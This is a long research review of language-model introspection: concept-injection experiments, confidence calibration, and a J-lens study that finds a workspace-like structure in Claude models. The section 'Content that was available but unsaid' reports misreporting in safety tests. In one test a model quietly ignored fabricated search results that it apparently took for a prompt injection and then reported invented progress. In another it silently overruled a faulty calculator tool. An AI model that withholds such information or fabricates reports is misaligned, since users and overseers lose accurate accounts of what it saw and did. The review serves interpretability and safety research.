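The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 if it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. This question is closer to what an ordinary user might ask, so a 20% success rate is probably a generous estimate of how well these models report on content in normal use. However, VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as saying that the experiments are "kind of on hard mode". The model had not been trained on the task, and had to notice the injection within a single pass through the network.

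Lindsey also tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in wrong yeses. Patterns of random numbers were also much less effective than real concepts at making the model report an injection. Even when Lindsey made them far stronger, they did so on only 9 of 100 trials.

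### Claiming a word that someone else wrote

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else has inserted into its response. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked if the model had meant to say it. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

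Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason why it had been thinking of bread. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. The model was therefore drawing on its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered, and not just judging from the text whether "bread" was a plausible reply.

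The report changed when the internal state changed, which is good evidence that the report was grounded in that state. The result also resembles choice blindness, in which people who are given the wrong photograph explain a choice they never made. Opus 4.1 likewise gave a sincere-sounding explanation for a word it had not chosen, and only the experimenter knew that the explanation was false.

The best layer for this effect was slightly over halfway through the model, and the best layer for detecting injected thoughts did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that models have several separate mechanisms for introspection, each suited to a different situation. Workspace theory would instead suggest that all such reports depend on a common hub. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) does describe a set of internal states that Claude can report better than the rest of its processing.

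### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the injection test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection was best, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama on at most 12.9%. These percentages leave out garbled replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, so comparing them with Claude's 20% somewhat favours Qwen and Llama.

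Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then default to a common, concrete word. If they had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald think models sometimes name the right concept because the injection keeps pushing them towards the concept's word while they answer. This is the same problem as in Lindsey's example of a model that says "love" only because an experimenter is stimulating the units for that word. Correct naming dropped sharply when they stopped the injection at the end of the question, which supports their explanation. Making the model say the injected word before the question raised Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer from 6.1%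 to 23.8%, while the largest improvement in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. A model that needs to see the word in its own text is not reporting an internal state in the sense that matters here.

Even the headline detection rate overstates the real effect. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, it also claimed on 29% of trials to detect a feeling of having hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some real effect remains. But *Introspection or entropy?*, which tests whether injections also push models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, concludes that current open-weight models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

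Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, make the best case that some information about content survives. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking the question. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so the concept could affect the answer only through the activations that the model stores as it reads. They then had the model choose from a list of nine concepts. From the model's late layers, they recovered 1.05 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of a possible 3.17. With other prompts they recovered up to 1.66 bits. However, the model's choices were very uneven. With the best prompt, it nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

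Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't separate recognising a concept from merely being more inclined to choose its name. That seems right. Picking from nine options is also much easier than naming a concept unprompted. Still, random noise could not have produced the result, so the stored activations carry some information about content, whether or not the model recognises it as its own thought.

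### A signal that does not reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the Qwen model's internal activations can show clear signs of an injection when its replies barely do. When they simply asked the model about an injection, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. But the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, showed a strong "yes" building up after about layer 48 of 64 and then fading in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their larger models. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value.

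Giving the model a document that explained how it might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Other results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues count against the idea that the model learned from the document how to introspect. The most accurate combination, at 84%, was a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text, and the explanatory document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Injection also shifted the Qwen model's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

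Uzay Macar and colleagues traced part of the machinery in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. In Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, they found a group of features in the later layers that push the model towards answering "no". They call these features gates (a different sense from workspace gating). The gates are most active when nobody has injected anything. Earlier in the network, a very large number of other features, called "evidence carriers", each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. When enough of them are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

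To test this account, they injected concepts but held the gates at the level they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's success at naming the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting a concept and naming it therefore depend mostly on different parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's experiments also suggest.

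The default "no" seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Macar and colleagues compared successive versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The raw model and a later version trained to imitate good replies both reported injections that weren't there. False alarms nearly disappeared only after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. This stage of training may also make models too ready to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's internal direction that drives refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

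So these models already have a crude monitor, but what it detects is often missing from what they say. In Dehaene and colleagues' terms, this is self-monitoring without global availability, which is the problem a workspace should solve. But the obstacle seems to be a learned habit of saying no, which a workspace would not remove, because a speech module can receive a signal and still deny it. Prompts, small edits and training have all made a large difference without a new module. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman's *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* reports that training raised detection to 100% in a small model.

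It is also unclear how informative this monitor is. Singh and colleagues, whose decoy trials showed models confusing odd prompts with injections, point out that a simple rule could pass the injection test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule's output would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would represent nothing about that state beyond its size. Gemma's circuit is more selective, because it responds to some concepts far better than others. But it still detects disturbances, and users seldom need to know whether a researcher has disturbed the model.

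Shiller concludes that such complicating factors account for much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. The models most likely to be capable of genuine introspection are ones that only their developers can examine, so he thinks it is now up to those developers to show that their models are different. Lindsey's figures come from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

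### Confidence, and acting on it

Language models are better at judging their answers than at reporting injected concepts. Lindsey cites work showing that large models assign reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice question if the format is right. In the small open models that Cacioli tested, similar internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

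Simple probes of a model's internal activity have predicted whether its answers are correct better than its stated confidence has, so the activity contains information that the model's reports leave out. An architecture that let the language-producing part of the model use all of this information might close that gap. To make the reports more reliable than that, it would have to generate better information about the model's own accuracy.

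Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may not be the best way to find out what it knows about itself, because its training text contains many statements like "I'm about 80% sure" that it could imitate. Another kind of test lets the model either answer a question or pass, with the same scoring as Phua's bets. If its chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model that passes mainly on questions it would have got wrong has some usable information about its own knowledge, whatever confidence it states.

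*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report, finds in tests that recent frontier models can judge their confidence in their own knowledge and base decisions on it. Their performance varies between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats, partly because models differ in how confident they must be before they commit to a decision.

Suppose two models are given the same four questions and correctly estimate their chances of being right at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. One answers whenever its chance is above 0.5, so it answers three questions and can expect 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 points. The other answers only above 0.8 and can expect 0.8 points. Their estimates are equally accurate, so the difference in score comes entirely from their thresholds for answering. A new monitor that raised a model's score on such a test might only have lowered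 the model's threshold, so an experimenter would need to measure type-2 AUROC as well.

Models do much worse when the question is about their abilities in general. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked current models from Anthropic and OpenAI to identify themselves and estimate how capable they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them which model they are. They identified their model family correctly but not the specific model. Most recent models underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Being able to browse the web and write code to test themselves hardly changed the models' estimates, and most of the changes came from working out how recent their training data was.

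Variengien describes these as quick results. He suggests that models base their picture of themselves on what people wrote about earlier systems, rather than on their own experience of solving hard problems in training. If so, a monitor that reads a model's current activations wouldn't help much, because the missing information is about the model's past performance. The car that Dehaene and colleagues imagined, which keeps and updates a list of what each of its parts can do, would be a better design to follow.

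Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which the mechanism that determined whether a model knew of a person or thing seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. Such a model could recognise a name and be confident that it knows the answer, but then fail to retrieve any facts. People have a similar experience when they are sure they know an actor's name but can't recall it.

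### How a model says it adds

The best-known test of a model's report on its own process comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They traced which internal features influenced which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum's rough size, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The rough size narrowed the answer to a few neighbouring numbers, and the last digit picked out 95.

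When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the traced computation showed no sign of it.

The mismatch is unsurprising, because the model learned to add by predicting the right answers to sums and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in that training rewarded the model for describing the method it used. Workspace theory gives another reason to expect the mismatch, because the model's two paths ran in parallel instead of passing one intermediate result after another through a workspace.

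One sum in one small model, which Anthropic has long since replaced, is limited evidence, but other studies point in the same direction. Lindsey cites a study by Laine and colleagues that gave models situations in which two rules applied equally well and asked which one they would follow. All the models did only marginally better than chance. Turpin and colleagues tested models that had learned to favour the first option, and these models also gave other reasons for their answers.

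One result is more encouraging. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different features of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately, although the weights didn't appear in the text. This shows that a model can hold accurate information about how it decides. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, though, the model may have stored this as a fact about itself during training. It would then be describing how it usually decides, and might give the same description when it had decided in some other way.

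When a model writes out its working before answering, the written steps can influence the answer and anyone can read them. The model may later describe those steps accurately, but another reader of the same text could give the same description.

### The dispute over the word "introspection"

Lindsey calls an accurate report introspective if it also passes his tests for grounding and internal registration, but he doesn't claim that introspection in this sense has the significance it has in people. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish use an even less demanding definition, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Views like this are known as the lightweight account.

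Zakharova thinks introspection is a source of self-knowledge because there is a subject who has the states and knows them as its own, and that the lightweight account leaves this subject out. A language model can write as if it were such a subject, but that doesn't show the subject exists, any more than a diary written by a novelist shows that the character exists. Each step of a conversation with a model is a separate computation, perhaps in a different data centre. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova argues that these steps are linked by a written record that the model rereads, which is not the kind of psychological continuity that makes a person the same subject over time.

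Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the written record of a conversation the same and changed only the model's stored activations, and the model's later answers changed. So something other than text connects one moment of a conversation to the next. This doesn't settle whether the connection is the right kind for a persisting subject, but a defender of the lightweight account can say that it doesn't need to be, since a fuel gauge can be accurate without being a subject.

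Zakharova allows that a subject might exist for only a moment, and makes a separate argument for that case. On her view, introspection is immune to mistakes about whose state it is. Someone can be wrong about whether they are hungry or anxious, but they can't sensibly think "someone is hungry, but is it me?" She argues that models lack this immunity because their reports rely on text that anyone could read. Her example is an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which models estimated their own temperature setting from something they had just written. A person could similarly read their own paragraph about elephants and judge that its author had been anxious, but they could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way.

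This is a strong objection to the temperature experiment, and Song and colleagues' results support it. It doesn't apply to concept injection in the same way, because a person reading the conversation couldn't tell that a concept had been injected. But the injection experiments also support Zakharova's conclusion, because Qwen, with a concept injected into its own activations, often said that a different model had received one. Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to a bias towards "yes" in that setting. They are probably right, but a system whose reports were immune to this kind of mistake would not have the bias.

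Her remaining argument is that many complex systems represent their own states and use the information to control themselves, yet nobody thinks they introspect, so a definition that includes them explains little. Kammerer and Frankish partly answer this by adding that introspection typically produces beliefs about one's own states, which a simple regulator doesn't have. The question then is what counts as a belief about a state. Singh and colleagues make the same point about experiments. They would want evidence of a distinct process that represents the model's own representations, and they say that even success on their decoy trials wouldn't establish it. The test in *Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Singh and colleagues think a model could do this just by running through what it would do.

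Someone who wants reliable reports can leave most of this dispute open, because what philosophers call a grounded report of an injection doesn't affect whether it is useful. The demand for specific content does matter in practice, because a user learns much less from "something is unusual" than from "I am relying on this assumption".

By that practical standard, reports on process are the weakest of the three today. Models' confidence in their answers is informative enough to act on, and it can be checked against an answer key to see how far to trust it. When reporting on content, models miss most injections, but the best ones seldom report one that isn't there. A model's account of how it reached an answer can be fluent and plausible but wrong, even for a two-digit sum, and researchers had to trace the computation inside the model to check it.

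## A workspace found inside trained language models

Something like a workspace seems to have formed in Anthropic's Claude models during training, though nobody designed them to have one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Anthropic, describes a small part of the models' internal activity that their reports and much of their silent reasoning draw on. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. If the team is right, engineers who build a workspace into a large language model are adding it to a system that already has one.

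### The J-lens and the J-space

For each token of a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the last layer, these numbers determine how likely each next token is. They are harder to interpret in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates them into words by measuring how a small change in the numbers affects what the model is likely to say, immediately or later.

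Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the numbers at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the numbers in the last layer at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how much a tiny change in the first alters the second, then average the result over positions and over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

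Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for each token, and "norm" rescales the numbers before $W_U$ is applied. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The older logit lens is the same calculation without $J_\ell$.

The averaging separates changes in activity that make a word more likely in general from those that do so in only one context. Suppose a change makes "spider" much more likely in one text about webs but has no effect on that word in 999 others. Its average effect is close to zero. A change that makes "spider" slightly more likely in almost every text has a larger average effect, so the J-lens picks it out.

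Every token in the model's vocabulary gets one direction at each layer. There are more of these directions than there are numbers in the list, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce any activity. The J-space therefore includes only what a few directions, usually at most 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. The J-space part of any activity is the nearest such mixture. After Anthropic announced the work, a reader on the forum LessWrong wrote that several people had seemed confused about this, and that at least one had mistaken the J-space for a fixed block of dimensions.

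The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the token the model is about to output. The workspace-like behaviour occurs in the layers between them.

### Changing a report by swapping a concept

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked highly in the J-lens, and the model duly answered "Soccer". To find out whether this activity caused the answer, they exchanged the amounts of soccer and rugby in the residual stream. If $V$ contains the two J-lens directions and $c$ the amount of each in the current activity, the swap is

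$$h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. Activity with 4 units of soccer and 1 of rugby would then have 1 of soccer and 4 of rugby, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby. The report was grounded, because it changed to match the altered state.

Because the researchers selected J-lens directions for their effect on what the model says, that effect is unsurprising. So they tested whether the rest of a concept's representation would work just as well. They represented each concept with the method from Lindsey's injection experiments, which doesn't involve the J-lens, and split the result into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then scaled the two parts to equal strength and repeated the swaps across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals.

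The table gives the results and those of a similar test of silent reasoning, described below. A swap of a report counted as a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers, so a successful swap did not always make the model say the new item.

| What the researchers swapped | Report shifted to the new item | Reasoning led to the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
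| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control. Swapping the remainder might still change reports indirectly, if later layers detected the new concept and wrote it into the J-space. The researchers therefore clamped the relevant J-space values, holding them at their levels from an undisturbed run at every layer and position. Swapping the remainder then had no effect on reports. So a small fraction of what the model represents about a concept accounts for nearly all of the model's ability to name that concept.

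### Reporting an injected thought

The team also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and wrote the start of its reply, claiming to have detected one. With nothing injected, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word already ranked highly in the J-lens while the model was reading the question, so this false report had an identifiable source. When the researchers injected the J-lens direction for "lightning" during the question, the model named lightning, and it did the same for most other injected concepts. Injecting only the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well as injecting a pure J-lens direction. Injecting the rest of the concept seldom worked, even at several times the strength.

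Because the reply already includes the claim that there is a thought, this version tests whether the model can name a concept, not whether it notices that one was injected. It is also open to Lederman and Mahowald's objection that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising anything, since a J-lens direction makes its word more likely by definition. Gurnee and colleagues answer that "lightning" appeared in the reply only where the model was naming the thought. That rules out a constant tendency to say the word, but even a weak push towards "lightning" would have its greatest effect where the sentence needs a noun to name the thought.

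A lesion gives better evidence that these reports depend on broadcasting. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that carry J-space content most strongly and faithfully, which cut the rate of reporting injected concepts from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in those layers did not reduce the rate. The targeted lesion changed the model's first choice of next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Nobody had designed this pathway, so the lesion could have left the reports intact, whereas the wiring of Phua's agents settled the outcomes of those lesions in advance.

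### Unspoken steps in reasoning

A workspace must hold contents that other processes use, not just words waiting to be said. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

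Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly because the "spider" direction contained a little of "eight", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

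A model might be able to use these hidden steps to report accurately on its own process. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. A model that could read those values back could say how it reached its answer, instead of reciting the method taught in school, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59. To test this, an experimenter could replace "spider" with "ant" in the hidden steps and then ask the model which animal it had thought of. If it answered "ant", it would be reporting the step it actually used, while "spider" would suggest that it had worked out the answer afresh from the question.

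Arithmetic might be a poor place to start, though. In a related test, the researchers swapped one number word for another in simple questions about numbers, and none of the 48 swaps at normal strength changed the answer as intended. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them doesn't match the directions for the number words.

### When reports and behaviour use different information

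Another experiment shows how a report can accurately reflect the workspace and still be wrong. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. The results were similar for all eight passages tested.

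So the altered model would call the passage French while continuing it in Spanish. For well-practised skills, the bottleneck doesn't make what Claude says and what it does use the same content. The same is true of people reaching for objects in a visual illusion.

Asking for a report can also change what the J-space contains. When a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping numbers there did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, the model answered "46", and a swap changed its answer to "65". An accurate answer therefore doesn't show that the number was accessible before anyone asked.

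The J-space can also hold things the model has only imagined. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A separate measure of how the model represented the code's language, which excluded the J-space, hardly changed, though it changed a great deal when the code really was Python. A report based on the J-space might therefore describe what someone told the model to think about rather than what it had detected. According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, a monitor's function is to tell the two apart.

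### What models lose without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions that need an unspoken step to almost zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which suggests that written notes can partly replace the J-space. Programs like MIRROR, which surround a model with text, may get some of their benefit this way.

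The same kind of ablation changed how models wrote about experience. Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of feeling and sensation when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness. With part of its J-space removed, it wrote fluently but in a flat, mechanical style. Its description of someone waiting by the phone for bad news became flat in the same way. The J-space appears to support vivid writing about anyone's experience, so a vivid self-description is poor evidence that a model is reading its own state.

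### Signs of self-monitoring

Three more experiments tested for traces of a monitor. Each compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the text predictor that Anthropic trained further to produce Sonnet 4.5.

In the first, Sonnet 4.5 played characters such as a demon or a poet, or continued conversations in which the assistant had drifted out of character. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the J-lens at the start of the model's turn, but not when it was speaking as Claude, and never in the base model.

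The second experiment used choices with no agreed right answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers found out which option the model preferred, then began its reply with the other one. "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the J-lens, much more strongly than in the base model or when the reply began with a plain factual error. Yet the model argued for the option it had not preferred in 88% of cases and never for its own. When the reply began with a factual error or a statement inconsistent with another person's known views, the model defended it only 3% of the time.

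In the last experiment, the researchers told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always entered the J-space. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. The "fail" and "damn" words did not appear in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

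Failed suppression is the most interesting case for self-reports because nothing in the copied sentence reveals it. By contrast, a reader of the conversation could see that the model was playing a part. But suppression failed so consistently that there were hardly any successes for comparison. "Damn" might be a response to the failure or to being told not to think of something, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two. A useful monitor would have to produce the signal when suppression fails and not when it works.

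None of the experiments compared these signals with whether the model's answers were right, so the signals aren't measures of confidence, and calibration and type-2 AUROC can't be calculated. But the J-lens could be used to measure confidence. In a study of whether models recognise tests, the researchers averaged the J-lens scores of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average score of a hundred unrelated words. The result separated moments that another interpretability tool had flagged as test-aware from other moments, with an AUROC of 0.853. An experimenter could calculate a similar score for words such as "unsure" and "wrong" just before the model answers trivia questions, then compare the scores with whether the answers were right.

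Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache's theory requires both global availability and self-monitoring for a machine to be conscious. They find clear evidence of global availability in Claude but only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring. They think that the base model already has a workspace, whereas self-monitoring seems to arrive with later training. They propose using the tests that psychologists use on people to find out whether the J-space registers errors, confidence and the limits of the model's knowledge.

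Another result from Gurnee and colleagues suggests where such a confidence signal might be lost. They blended the input for two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's activity reflected the proportions. From about a third of the way through, it had usually settled on one country or the other, and the J-space part settled sooner than the rest. This resembles ignition, and also the loss of information about uncertainty that Dehaene suspects in the human workspace. If evidence about answers behaves the same way, a monitor that reads only the J-space could not detect how evenly the evidence had been split, and would need to read the earlier layers as well.

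### Content that was available but unsaid

A model can also have relevant content in its J-space without reporting it. In a safety test, an automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and releasing unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these allegations, and instead invented progress in interpretability and reported that.

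At a position inside the fabricated results, the J-lens showed many words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate an AI system. It didn't mention this in its reply, although the information would have been useful to the user and was in the part of the model's activity that contributes to what it says. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, words such as "honest" and "disclosure" appeared in the J-lens.

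In another test, a calculator tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model gave 491 without telling the user that it had overruled the tool, and "secret" appeared in the J-lens just after the wrong result. Such words need careful interpretation, because "hiding" had appeared even before the tool answered. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to instructions that described tool calls as private.

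These cases resemble the people in choice blindness experiments who notice that the picture is wrong and say nothing. More broadcasting would not have helped, because the content was already available. The J-space may even help a model withhold information. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model 63 descriptions that hinted at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The model seems to need an accessible representation of a word to avoid saying it.

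### A set, a stream or a workspace

Whether the J-space deserves to be called a workspace is a separate question from whether it affects reports. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims:

- **A privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **A privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects other processes.
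- **A workspace as the theory describes it.** The stream also connects specialised modules, and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

They find strong evidence for a privileged set and promising signs of a stream, such as the attention heads that carry J-space content. But those heads scored well on average, so each might carry only some of the content or carry it imperfectly. The wide influence of J-lens directions also does not prove that they share a mechanism, since the J-lens is designed to find influential directions. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that Claude has separate modules, which a full workspace would need.

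This matters for self-reports because a stream would let one monitor cover everything the model can report. If the accessible representations are only a set, each kind of representation might reach the model's output by its own route. A model could then report reliably which country it was thinking of but not which plan it was following, so researchers would have to test each kind of report separately.

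The J-space has a limited capacity, but it is hard to measure. About 25 directions are active at once, but several often belong to one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment across the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. These limits differ from a person's because attention lets the model look back at what it computed earlier in the text. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues add that a true workspace might hold concepts that the J-lens misses, in which case these counts are too low.

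The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the researchers kept little of workspace theory beyond what naturally accompanies reportability. He also points out that they set the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the data, and that by their own account the logit lens already captures much of the same structure.

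The last two points are accurate, and Gurnee and colleagues concede both. These points weaken the claim to have found a sharply bounded structure with a uniquely suitable tool, but it would matter little for self-reports if a simpler tool found the same content. Hoel's main objection is strongest against treating the J-space as evidence of consciousness. Reportability is the relevant property for judging whether reports are accurate, and it did not guarantee the other findings. The J-lens could have found words that the model was ready to say but never used in working out how many legs an animal has.

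### Replications in open models

Outsiders can't run these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its parameters. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and colleagues repeated several of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up and that the evidence for some kind of working memory in language models is overwhelming, but takes no strong position on whether this memory counts as a global workspace.

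The detailed results were weaker than those for Claude. Swapping concepts had a positive but weak effect on the model's reports. The boundaries between groups of layers were less clear, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect on the J-space. In questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, using pairs such as France and Paris whose representations are closely related. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, which Nanda says could be due to the team's own errors or a less capable model.

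Nanda's team also found a possible sign of uncertainty. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does this mean". Four of these tokens appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences, puns, crossword clues and gibberish, and they were much rarer in Wikipedia articles. When the researchers steered the model's activity away from them, the model more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. But removing the tokens' directions had little effect, the steering experiment used only two prompts of each type, and the tokens were also fairly common in ordinary chat. If the finding holds up, these tokens would be closer to a monitor than "damn" is, because they would track how well the model had understood something. Nobody has yet tested whether they predict the model's mistakes.

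Others have tried the method on smaller models. The programming project *JLence* rebuilt the J-lens from its description for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and checked its calculation against a separate method, which matched to within 1% to 2%. This confirms that outsiders can compute the lens, but does not show that these models have a workspace. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work neither establishes nor rules out subjective experience.

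### What building in a workspace would add

Given these findings, a large language model without an added workspace can no longer serve as a control that lacks one. An experiment would measure what an explicit workspace adds to the one that training has already produced. That benefit could be small, though it could be greater in small models. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size, but their swaps worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in the larger models. Most workspace designs built so far have been small networks, so their results may not carry over to large ones.

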